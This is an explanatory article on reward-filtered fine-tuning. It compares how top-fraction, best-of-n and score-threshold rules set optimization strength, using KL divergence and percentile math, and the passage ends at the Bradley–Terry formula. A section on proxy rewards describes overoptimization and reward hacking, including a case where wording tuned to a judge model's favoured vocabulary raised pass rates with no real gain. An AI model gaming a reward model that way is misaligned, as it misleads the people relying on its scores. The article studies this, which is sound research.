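# Filter cutoffs in reward-filtered fine-tuning: how top-fraction, best-of-n and fixed-score rules set optimization strength

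## What is filtered fine-tuning, and what does it mean to optimize harder?

Filtered fine-tuning trains a language model on its own better answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a reward model scores them, and a rule determines which answers to keep. The reward model is a network, usually trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better, that gives each prompt and answer a number. The language model then trains on the kept answers with the same next-token loss used for human-written examples. Developers use the method after pretraining, when they turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it is a simpler relative of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that stage, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented techniques in the field.

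How hard the fine-tuning optimizes depends mainly on how strict the filtering rule is. If the rule keeps nearly every answer, the model learns to write roughly as it already did, but if it keeps only one in a thousand, the model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highest, which may not be what people wanted.

### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a model samples eight answers to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" A language model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers. The eight answers come from the base distribution, which depends on the model and on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much the draws vary. The table gives the answers illustrative scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

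| Answer | Score | Top quarter | Best of 8 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | | | |
| B | 1.0 | kept | | kept |
| C | −1.7 | | | |
| D | 0.6 | | | kept |
| E | −0.1 | | | |
| F | 1.6 | kept | kept | kept |
| G | −1.1 | | | |
| H | −0.5 | | | |

A top-fraction filter keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the answers, so with q at one quarter it keeps B and F. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps only the highest scorer, which is F here. Its generalization, top-k of n, keeps the k highest. A fixed-score threshold keeps every answer that scores above a set number τ, so with τ at 0.5 it keeps B, D and F. The acceptance rate, or share of sampled answers kept, is 25% for the top-fraction filter, 12.5% for best-of-n and 37.5% for the fixed-score threshold.

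On a harder prompt, every score might be 1.5 lower. The top-fraction filter and best-of-8 would keep the same answers, while the threshold would keep none.

The model trains on the responses that pass the filter, together with those kept from thousands of other prompts. One cycle of sampling, filtering and training is called a round. Some pipelines stop after one round, while others, such as ReST, sample again from the updated model.

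The rule can also rank answers across prompts instead of within each one, and that changes which prompts the model trains on. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each. Taking the best answer per prompt yields one from every prompt, while taking the five best answers overall yields two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. A filter that only checks correctness can skew the training data in the same way. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and kept the correct ones. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers.

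### The kept set as a target

Which eight answers turn up is an accident. To see what the filter does on average, imagine drawing eight answers to the same prompt over and over and pooling whatever the rule keeps. How often an answer y appears in the pool depends on how often the base distribution produces it and how often the rule keeps it once produced:

π(y) = π₀(y) · a(y) / A

Here π₀ is the base distribution, a(y) is the chance that a sampled copy of y survives, and A is the acceptance rate for the prompt. The pool is a distribution over answers the base model could already write, but in different proportions. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place best-of-n and most other alignment methods in one family of such distributions, each formed by multiplying the base distribution by a weight that never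 falls as the reward rises.

Training on the pool moves the model toward π. The next-token loss on kept answers is a cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the pool. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the pool's. Gui and colleagues state this for best-of-n samples, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) has the corresponding result for a filter that drops every answer without a positive reward.

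The filter sets a target, but the model may not reach it. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal gains over the starting model when they used plain fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, which they attribute to the method's inefficient use of data. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, the loss itself also encourages the model to stay near the distribution that produced the samples when there are no negative examples.

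### "Rejection sampling" usually means best-of-n

Many papers call all this "rejection sampling", a term from statistics, where it has a stricter meaning. The statistical procedure samples from a target distribution that can't be sampled directly. It draws from a proposal distribution that is easy to sample, and it needs a number M such that the target probability never exceeds M times the proposal probability. It keeps each draw x with probability target(x) / (M · proposal(x)), so the kept draws follow the target exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this procedure and warns that many authors use its name for best-of-n.

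Best-of-n has no random acceptance step, and whether it keeps F depends on the other seven answers. It is still related to rejection sampling. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) accept a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted, and a larger β reflects less trust in the reward model. At β = 0.5, their default, the first pass over the eight Moon answers accepts F with certainty, B with probability 0.30, D with probability 0.14 and C almost never. As β approaches zero, only the top scorer is accepted, so Liu and colleagues treat the best-of-n and top-k filters of earlier RLHF papers as a limiting case of rejection sampling.

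Filtering with a fixed score threshold τ is rejection sampling in the statistician's sense. The target is the base distribution restricted to answers that score above τ, so answers above τ are accepted with probability 1 and those below it with probability 0.

Researchers use "rejection sampling" and "best-of-N" inconsistently. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats them as the same thing. Lambert distinguishes them by what happens afterwards, since rejection sampling ends in fine-tuning, while best-of-N only picks an answer to show the user. Chaudhry uses "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" for keeping every correct answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses the same phrase for a pipeline that keeps answers whose reward reaches a threshold set for each task, with some further checks. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses "best-of-N rejection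 sampling" for a hybrid that keeps the top candidate only if its score is positive. These rules differ greatly in how strongly they select, so the term "rejection sampling" alone doesn't indicate how hard a run optimizes.

### The score is a proxy

Suppose answer F is fluent and well organized but wrongly attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, a common mistake. Answer B correctly explains, in plainer prose, that we see varying amounts of the Moon's sunlit half. All three rules keep F, and best-of-8 keeps only F.

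The filter uses a number called the proxy reward, which is meant to track true quality. The two differ because human labels are scarce and because nobody knows how to write down everything that makes an answer good. True quality is also expensive to measure, so researchers often simulate it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the small models while tracking the large one's score. Past some point, the proxy reward kept rising while the large model's score fell, which they call overoptimization.

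A simple model shows how filtering can keep overrated answers even when the reward model is decent. In this model, each score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an answer's expected quality above average is then its score above average multiplied by the fraction of score variance that comes from quality. If noise and quality vary equally, an answer that scores 1.6 above average is on average only 0.8 better than average, and the rest of its lead is noise. This is the winner's curse, also seen in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that it worsens with more candidates, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer.

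Picking the top scorer on a small test can greatly overstate its advantage. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, picked the rewrite that scored best on a small set of test items, and checked it on held-out items. When they selected on 16 items, the winner's real advantage over its competitors was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting.

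That experiment is about sampling noise, which a bigger test set would shrink. A reward model's errors are worse in one respect, because they repeat. If it overrates answers with headings, it does so across many prompts, and a model can learn to use headings. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses that this can happen without anything in the system representing the flaw, because keeping high scorers is enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. In one production case he reports, a revised prompt used a judge model's favoured vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects did not change.

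Some reward model errors do no damage. Wahi gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. It is miscalibrated but still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n selection loses nothing. In the simple noise model, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality declines only if the errors grow in the high-scoring tail.

### Three measures of optimization strength

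Optimizing harder means moving the distribution of answers further toward high proxy reward. There are three common ways to measure how far it has moved, and they can disagree.

The most common is KL divergence. Draw answers from the new distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and base probability, and average:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt have headings, and filtering raises this to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of answers within either group. The KL divergence is then 0.6 · ln 3 + 0.4 · ln 0.5, or about 0.38 nats.

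The maximum density ratio is the largest factor by which the filter multiplies any answer's probability. In the headings example it is 3. This ratio is also the smallest M that the statistician's procedure could use, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses it to analyze approximate rejection sampling. The KL divergence is an average of the log ratio, so it is never more than the logarithm of the maximum (here 1.10). The maximum ratio also limits how bad the worst case can be. If the base model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 draws, a filter with a maximum ratio of 3 cannot raise that above 3 in 10,000, however high the reward model scores the answer. By the formula for the pool, the ratio is at most 1/A, so a filter that keeps a quarter of the answers to a prompt can at most quadruple the probability of any one of them.

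Another measure of optimization strength is the gain in mean score, in standard deviations of the base distribution's scores. Animal breeders call this gain the selection differential. For the Moon prompt, the kept answers average 1.3 under the top-quarter filter, 1.6 under best-of-8 and 1.07 under the threshold, on a scale where one standard deviation is about 1. These averages come from one sample of eight answers. Hu and Tang give an expected value of 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four draws from a normal distribution.

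KL divergence limits this gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that when rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the base can raise the mean by at most σ√(2K). They prove this for true reward, but the same argument applies to a proxy score that follows a bell curve. Half a nat can raise the mean by at most one standard deviation, and two nats by at most two. The bound can fail for other distributions. If answers with headings score 2 and all others score 0, the headings example gains a full standard deviation at 0.38 nats, although the formula would allow only 0.87 standard deviations.

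KL divergence is the usual measure of optimization strength, but it is poor for comparing different kinds of training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect on the score. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without improving the score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. It is much safer to use KL to compare filters of the same kind.

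### Percentiles instead of scores

Reward scores have no natural unit. Gui and colleagues note that when preference judgements are the only evidence about a reward, any rescaling that keeps the order fits them equally well. A score of 1.6 from one reward model therefore can't be compared with a 1.6 from another. Even within one model, 1.6 may be an excellent score on one prompt and an ordinary score on the next.

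The percentile transform removes the unit by replacing each score with the share of base-distribution answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, call the result a quantile reward and estimate it by sampling a batch of reference answers to each prompt and ranking the scored answer against them. Estimated from the eight Moon answers alone, D's percentile is 0.75, because D scores at least as high as six of them, including itself.

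If ties are rare, percentiles under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of the answers lie in the top tenth. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls the percentile a calibrated reward. It shows that this even spread holds for any base policy and reward model, and that rescaling the original scores without changing their order leaves the percentiles unchanged. Top-fraction and best-of-n filters use only the order of the scores, so they have the same effect on percentiles for every base policy and reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) can therefore compare several reward models at the same n and treat them all as facing equal optimization pressure.

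The values are no longer evenly spread when answers tie. If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong and half are right, the definition used by Matrenok and colleagues gives every right answer a value of 1 and every wrong one 0.5. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so right answers get 0.75 and wrong ones get 0.25.

The transform also discards the distances between scores. On a prompt where all the answers are about equally good, one of them still lands near percentile 1. A rank-based filter therefore selects just as hard on that prompt as on one where the answers differ widely, although most of what it selects for there is noise. A fixed-score threshold does respond to those distances, but the same τ sits at a different percentile on each prompt.

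## How strongly do top-fraction, best-of-n and top-k rules select in one round?

When ties are rare, percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under any base model and reward model, so we can calculate how strong a rank-based filter is without running an experiment. The base distribution has a density of 1 across this range, and the filter raises the density near the top and lowers it elsewhere.

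Write u for an answer's percentile, a(u) for the chance that an answer at that percentile survives, and A for the acceptance rate. By the formula for the kept pool, the filter multiplies the answer's probability by

w(u) = a(u) / A

The largest value of w is the maximum density ratio, and the average of ln w over the kept answers is the KL divergence. The average of u over the kept answers is the mean percentile, which is also a win rate because it equals the chance that a kept answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model. The mean score is the average of the scores at each percentile, weighted by w, and *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) computes it this way for best-of-n.

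### The top-fraction filter boosts every kept answer equally

A top-fraction filter with fraction q keeps only the answers above percentile 1 − q. The acceptance rate is q, so the density is 1/q above that percentile and 0 below it. With q at 10%, every answer in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely.

The log ratio is therefore the same for every kept answer, and averaging it changes nothing:

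KL = ln(1/q), maximum ratio = 1/q, mean percentile = 1 − q/2

Keeping the top 10% costs 2.30 nats and gives a win rate of 95%. Each halving of q adds another 0.69 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the same KL and win rate for a rule called rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time until one reaches a set score. When that score is at the prompt's own 1 − q percentile, the rule is a top-fraction filter and needs 1/q draws on average. The paper also gives a way to estimate the KL without knowing q. If the rule stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1. Its expected value is exactly ln(1/q).

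### Best-of-n favours the top without a cutoff

An answer at percentile u wins a best-of-n contest if the other n − 1 answers all score lower. Each does so with probability u, so the answer survives with probability u^(n−1). One answer in n survives overall, so the density is

w(u) = n · u^(n−1)

The ratio reaches n only at the very top of the scale. With n = 10, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 50 times less likely. To get the KL, average the logarithm of w over the winners:

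KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln u] du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n over the winners. The KL is smaller than the logarithm of the maximum ratio because most winners have a ratio below the maximum. For best-of-10, the KL is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, where 2.30 is the logarithm of the maximum ratio.

Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against one fresh answer from the base model. Beirami and colleagues explain intuitively that each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n wins whenever the best one is among its n candidates.

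### Best-of-K is not a cutoff at the top 1/K

RAFT is an early filtered fine-tuning method that keeps the best of K answers to each prompt. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) lists 1/K among its settings as the "acceptance ratio", which is accurate because one answer in K survives. But 1/K is not a fixed quantile, so best-of-10 is not the same as training the model on the top tenth of its answers.

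Best-of-10 keeps an answer from outside the top tenth whenever all ten answers fall outside it, which happens with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A larger K doesn't help, because the chance that best-of-K misses the top 1/K rises toward 1/e, about 37%. If one batch of ten contains three answers from the top tenth and the next contains none, best-of-10 keeps one answer from each batch, while a true top-10% filter keeps all three from the first and none from the second.

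Best-of-10 and keeping the top 10% both retain a tenth of the samples and have a maximum density ratio of 10, but the KL divergence is 1.40 nats for best-of-10 and 2.30 for the top 10%. The gap between best-of-K and keeping the top 1/K is (K − 1)/K nats, which approaches 1 as K grows. Measured by KL, best-of-10 is about as strong as keeping the top 25%, and for large K, best-of-K is roughly as strong as keeping the top 2.7/K.

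### When the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound

Many papers use ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-10 returns the worse answer only if all ten draws produce it, which has probability 1/1024. The true KL is then 0.69 nats, against 1.40 from the formula. The gap widens as n rises, because the formula grows without limit while the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, since an answer that starts at probability one half can at most double in probability. The win rate also levels off at 75%, since a tie counts as half a win.

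For a finite set of answers with distinct scores, the exact probability that best-of-n returns y is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the share of base answers scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share scoring strictly lower. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 10 and δ at one in 100,000, that is less than 0.002 nats. A model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so the formula is usually safe for essays and explanations. It is unsafe for short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tried it with Google's Gemma 9B on hand-picked prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", and found it loose by n ≈ 20 on the prompts where a few answers dominate. They offer a better estimator that takes into account how likely the base model was to produce the selected answer.

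Ties between different answers cause a similar problem. If a checker marks half the answers right and the rest wrong, best-of-n with random tie-breaking can double the probability of each right answer but can't favour one right answer over another, so the KL again stays below 0.69. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the upper bound survives such ties, provided the filter treats answers with the same score alike. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

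Beirami and colleagues point out that papers plotting reward against the formula's KL make best-of-n look less efficient than it is, because the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the original model.

### Top-k of n lies between the two rules

A strict top-fraction filter needs each answer's percentile under the base distribution, which a developer with eight samples doesn't have. In the Moon example, "keep the top quarter" of eight answers therefore means keeping the top 2 of 8.

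Under top-k of n, an answer survives if at most k − 1 of the other answers beat it. Each of the n − 1 others beats an answer at percentile u with probability 1 − u, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the density is

w(u) = (n/k) · Σ C(n−1, j) · (1−u)^j · u^(n−1−j), summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

where C(n−1, j) counts the ways to choose which j answers are better. An answer at the very top always survives, so the maximum ratio is n/k. For the mean percentile, note that n random draws cut the scale into n + 1 gaps of equal average size. The i-th best draw therefore sits at (n + 1 − i)/(n + 1) on average, and averaging over the k kept answers gives

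mean percentile = (2n − k + 1) / (2(n + 1))

With k = 1, these expressions reduce to those for best-of-n. As n grows with k/n fixed at q, the share of a batch that beats an answer at percentile u approaches 1 − u. The answer's chance of survival therefore approaches 0 if u is below 1 − q and 1 if u is above it, so top-k of n becomes the top-fraction filter.

The rules below all keep a quarter of the samples. The last column gives the mean gain in standard deviations for normally distributed scores.

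| Rule | KL (nats) | Maximum ratio | Mean percentile | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 of 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| Top 2 of 8 | 0.83 | 4 | 83.3% | 1.14 |
| Top 8 of 32 | 1.10 | 4 | 86.4% | 1.24 |
| Exact top quarter | 1.39 | 4 | 87.5% | 1.27 |

The KL more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the acceptance rate and the maximum ratio stay the same. A developer who reports only "we kept the top 25%" therefore omits how many samples were ranked together, which affects the KL. The mean gain approaches its limit faster than the KL does. At 8 of 32, the mean gain has reached 97% of its limit, and the KL has reached 80%.

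### The rules compared on normal scores

Researchers in evolutionary computing used these rules long before they were applied to language models. They call best-of-n tournament selection and the top-fraction filter truncation selection. Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* collects formulas for the mean gain, which that field calls selection intensity. For a top-fraction filter on normal scores, the gain is φ(z)/q, where q is the fraction kept, z is the cutoff score in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. For best-of-n, the gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws. A University of Washington table lists this maximum for n up to 39, and numerical integration of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the value for n = 100.

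| Rule | KL (nats) | Maximum ratio | Win rate | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.69 | 2 | 75.0% | 0.80 |
| Top 25% | 1.39 | 4 | 87.5% | 1.27 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 10 | 95.0% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 100 | 99.5% | 2.67 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 10 | 90.9% | 1.54 |
| Best of 30 | 2.43 | 30 | 96.8% | 2.04 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 |

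Which rule selects more strongly depends on what the comparison holds fixed. At a maximum ratio of 10, the top-10% filter raises the mean score by 1.75 standard deviations, and best-of-10 raises it by 1.54. No rule with this maximum ratio can produce a higher mean score than the top-10% filter, because the filter gives the best answers the largest allowed boost and discards the rest.

At equal KL the order reverses, and best-of-n gains more. Best-of-26 has the same KL as the top-10% filter, 2.30, but gains 1.98 standard deviations instead of 1.75. However, its maximum ratio is higher, at 26, so the limit on the worst case is looser.

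Best-of-16 gains 1.77 at a KL of 1.84, and the top-10% filter gains about the same. The scores best-of-16 keeps also vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.41 for the filter. Cantú-Paz repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that, of two methods with the same selection intensity, the one that leaves more variance is preferable. In genetic algorithms, selection in the next generation depends on that variance, and the same is roughly true of a filtered fine-tuning run that samples again from its updated model. But best-of-16 needs 16 samples per kept answer, while the top-10% filter needs ten on average.

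Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n achieves a better win rate for a given KL divergence, while sampling until an answer reaches a reward threshold raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

### How close does best-of-n come to the best possible trade-off?

Mroueh shows that the ceiling of σ√(2·KL) on gains in mean score holds for any score distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's (sub-Gaussian), and that no algorithm can exceed it. If the base scores have somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling rises by a term proportional to the KL. For normally distributed scores at a KL of 2.30 nats, the ceiling is 2.15 standard deviations. Best-of-26 reaches 92% of it, and the top-10% filter reaches 82%.

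Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest possible win rate against the base model at a fixed KL. This policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the answer's reward percentile and the constant c sets the strength. RLHF would produce the same policy if the reward were the percentile instead of the raw score. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum at every n, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

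When selection is mild, a top-fraction filter wins much less often than best-of-n at the same KL. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and wins 66.7% of the time. A top-fraction filter with that KL keeps the top 82% of answers and wins only 58.8% of the time, because it removes the worst 18% and doesn't distinguish among the rest. The gap is smaller at the KL of best-of-10, where best-of-n wins 91% of the time and the top-fraction filter wins 88%.

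This near-optimality is specific to win rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that draw samples from a base model and evaluate them, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. It is suboptimal for expected reward, where the best guarantees require more elaborate algorithms. Win rate measures only how often an answer is better, while expected reward also depends on how much better it is.

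KL is only one summary of the density ratios, and others can rank the rules differently. Mroueh derives several for best-of-n. Total variation is the share of probability that a filter moves from some answers to others, and it is 90% for the top-10% filter, 84% for best-of-26 and 70% for best-of-10. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratios, so it gives large boosts more weight. It is 9.0 for the top-10% filter but 12.3 for best-of-26. At equal KL, best-of-26 therefore moves less probability overall but concentrates it more on the highest-scoring answers.

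Mroueh uses total variation to bound the gap between the gain in true quality and the gain in proxy reward. If the reward model's error never exceeds ε on any answer, the gap is at most 2ε times the total variation. That is 1.4ε for best-of-10 and at most 2ε for any n. This error limit is a very strong assumption, since a reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few strange answers.

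### Every filter solves a KL-regularized problem, but with a different reward

RLHF usually maximizes the mean reward minus a penalty, α times the KL divergence from the starting model, which discourages the model from moving too far from where it started. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) explains why filtered fine-tuning also limits this divergence, even without an explicit penalty. The paper deals mainly with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, but its argument applies equally to text. Its general method is called GRAFT.

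The policy that maximizes mean reward minus α·KL has a known form. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/α) and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. A filter multiplies the base probability by the survival chance a(y) and rescales. The two policies are therefore identical if the reward is

r̂(y) = α · ln a(y)

So the kept pool is the exact solution of a KL-regularized problem, with r̂ in place of the reward model's score. If the survival chance never falls as the score rises, r̂ is a non-decreasing function of the original reward. The value of α is arbitrary, since only r̂/α affects the result.

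For a top-fraction filter, r̂/α is 0 above the cutoff and minus infinity below it. For top-k of n, it is the logarithm of the binomial sum. When k = 1, the sum has only one term, so r̂/α is (n − 1)·ln u.

Anil and colleagues give a different formula for this last case. They write M for the number of samples and F for the percentile, and give the reshaped reward for keeping one answer as M log F. It should be (M − 1) log F, which follows from their own general formula and matches their separate M = 2 example, log F. The M = 1 case confirms this, because the filter then keeps the only answer there is, so the reshaped reward must be flat, and M log F is not. The printed formula describes best-of-(M + 1). The error is negligible at M = 100, but at M = 4 it would raise the KL from 0.64 to 0.81 nats.

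Because of this reshaping, best-of-n mostly penalizes ordinary answers and distinguishes little among excellent ones. For best-of-10, moving an answer from the 50th percentile to the 90th raises r̂/α by 5.3, while moving it from the 90th to the very top adds only 0.95. Best-of-10 can never multiply an answer's probability by more than 10, whereas under an RLHF objective on the raw score, exp(reward/α) can multiply the probability of an answer with an extremely high score by a huge factor. So despite the equivalence, filtering and RLHF with the same reward model aim at the same policy only if the filter accepts answers at random, with a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), as in statistical rejection sampling.

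In their text-to-image experiments, Anil and colleagues kept the top 10 of 100 images on one set of prompts and the top 1 of 4 on another. By the formulas above, these filters have KL divergences of about 2.0 and 0.64 nats, a threefold difference. On the same benchmark, an automatic score of how well images match their prompts rose from 66.9 out of 100 to 70.5 and 71.0 for the two fine-tuned models. Because the training prompts also differed, these results don't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

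### Why each extra sample adds less

Suppose a developer has drawn n answers and considers drawing one more. The new answer changes the outcome only if it beats all the others, and since any of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, that has probability 1/(n + 1). When it does win, it improves on the previous best by the gap between the top two of n + 1 draws, which averages 1/(n + 2) on the percentile scale. The expected improvement is the product:

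1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

The fifth sample raises the mean percentile by 3.3 points, the eleventh by 0.76 and the hundred-and-first by 0.01.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for any quantity that varies smoothly with the percentile, such as the mean score. An extra sample changes the quantity's average by the same factor, 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), times its slope near percentile 1 − 1/n. Normally distributed scores rise more steeply toward the top percentiles, which partly offsets the shrinking factor. The eleventh sample adds 0.048 standard deviations to the mean score and the thirty-first adds 0.014, a drop by a factor of 3.5, while the gain in percentile drops by a factor of 7.5.

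Doubling the number of samples doesn't keep the gains steady either. Going from 2 samples to 4 adds 0.47 standard deviations, and the next three doublings add 0.39, 0.34 and 0.30. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a handy approximation to the expected maximum of n normal draws, which they fitted for n up to 100 million:

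(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

By this formula, a developer who uses best-of-10 would need about 110 samples per prompt to gain one more standard deviation, and about 2,900 to gain another. A million samples would give a total gain of only 4.9 standard deviations.

Drawing more samples also concentrates the selection in a smaller top fraction of the distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues note that about half of best-of-64 picks come from above the 99th percentile. The result then depends almost entirely on how accurately the reward model ranks the top few percent of answers.

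## Why does a fixed score threshold select harder on some prompts than on others?

A fixed-score threshold selects harder on some prompts than on others because the number of answers that clear τ depends on how well the model handles the prompt and how high the reward model tends to score answers to it. Rank-based filters select equally hard on every prompt as long as ties are rare.

### Every prompt has its own acceptance rate

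Let q(x) be the share of base answers to prompt x that score above τ. The threshold keeps the top q(x) of those answers, so on that prompt it acts exactly like a top-fraction filter with fraction q(x). The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of ln(1/q(x)) from the base distribution and a maximum density ratio of 1/q(x).

The table applies the 0.5 threshold from the Moon example to three prompts. Each prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only the mean differs between prompts.

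| Mean score | Acceptance rate | KL (nats) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 31% | 1.18 | 3.2 |
| −1.5 | 2.3% | 3.78 | 44 |

The filter rejects almost no samples on the easiest prompt, but on the hardest it selects about as strongly as keeping the top 1 in 44. The spread of the scores also matters. A prompt with a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 0.25 would also have an acceptance rate of 2.3%.

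The threshold also changes the mix of prompts. If each of the three prompts gets the same number of samples, the easiest supplies 72% of the kept answers, the middle one 26% and the hardest 2%. So the filter selects most strongly on the prompt where it leaves the least data. With eight samples per prompt, there is an 83% chance that the hardest prompt contributes nothing.

### Splitting the total between prompts and answers

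To measure both effects at once, treat the kept pool as a distribution over pairs of a prompt and an answer. Let p(x) be the share of samples drawn for prompt x. The overall acceptance rate is then

A = Σ p(x) · q(x)

Every pair that passes becomes 1/A times as likely and every other pair disappears, so the total KL is ln(1/A). The share of kept data that belongs to prompt x is

p′(x) = p(x) · q(x) / A

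For a kept pair, the log ratio ln(1/A) is the sum of ln(q(x)/A), which is the change in the prompt's share, and ln(1/q(x)), which is the boost to the answer within its prompt. Averaging over the kept pairs gives

ln(1/A) = Σ p′(x) · ln(p′(x)/p(x)) + Σ p′(x) · ln(1/q(x))

The sum containing ln(p′/p) is the KL divergence between the new mix of prompts and the old one. The other sum is the average strength of answer selection across the kept data.

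Suppose a run uses two prompts equally often, with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.01. The overall acceptance rate is 0.255, so the total KL divergence of the filtered data from the unfiltered data is ln(1/0.255), or 1.37 nats. After filtering, the easy prompt supplies 98% of the data and the hard one 2%. This change in the prompt mix accounts for 0.60 nats, and selection among answers to each prompt accounts for 0.77.

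The 0.77 figure is an average over the training data, in which the hard prompt barely appears. If the model learned its target perfectly on both prompts and users kept sending them equally often, its average distance from the base across users' prompts would be (0.69 + 4.61)/2, or 2.65 nats. The figure computed from the overall acceptance rate always falls between these two averages, provided every prompt has some answers above τ. In practice, a model that sees so few answers to the hard prompt will probably fall well short of its target there, so 2.65 is best read as the average distance to the target rather than the distance the model will move.

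Keeping the top 25.5% of answers to each prompt would give the same acceptance rate and the same total of 1.37 nats. The 1.37 nats would all come from choosing among answers, because the mix of prompts would not change.

Under this formula, each prompt contributes to answer selection in proportion to q(x) · ln(1/q(x)), which is largest when q(x) is about 37% and falls to zero as q(x) approaches 0% or 100%. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right supply plenty of data, but the filter removes few of their answers, so selection is weak. Selection is strong on prompts the model nearly always gets wrong, but few of their answers reach the training set.

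### The same score can mean different things on different prompts

If a low acceptance rate always meant that the model answered a prompt badly, a single τ would at least apply one standard everywhere. Most reward models give no such assurance, because of how they learn. Human labellers usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

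P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

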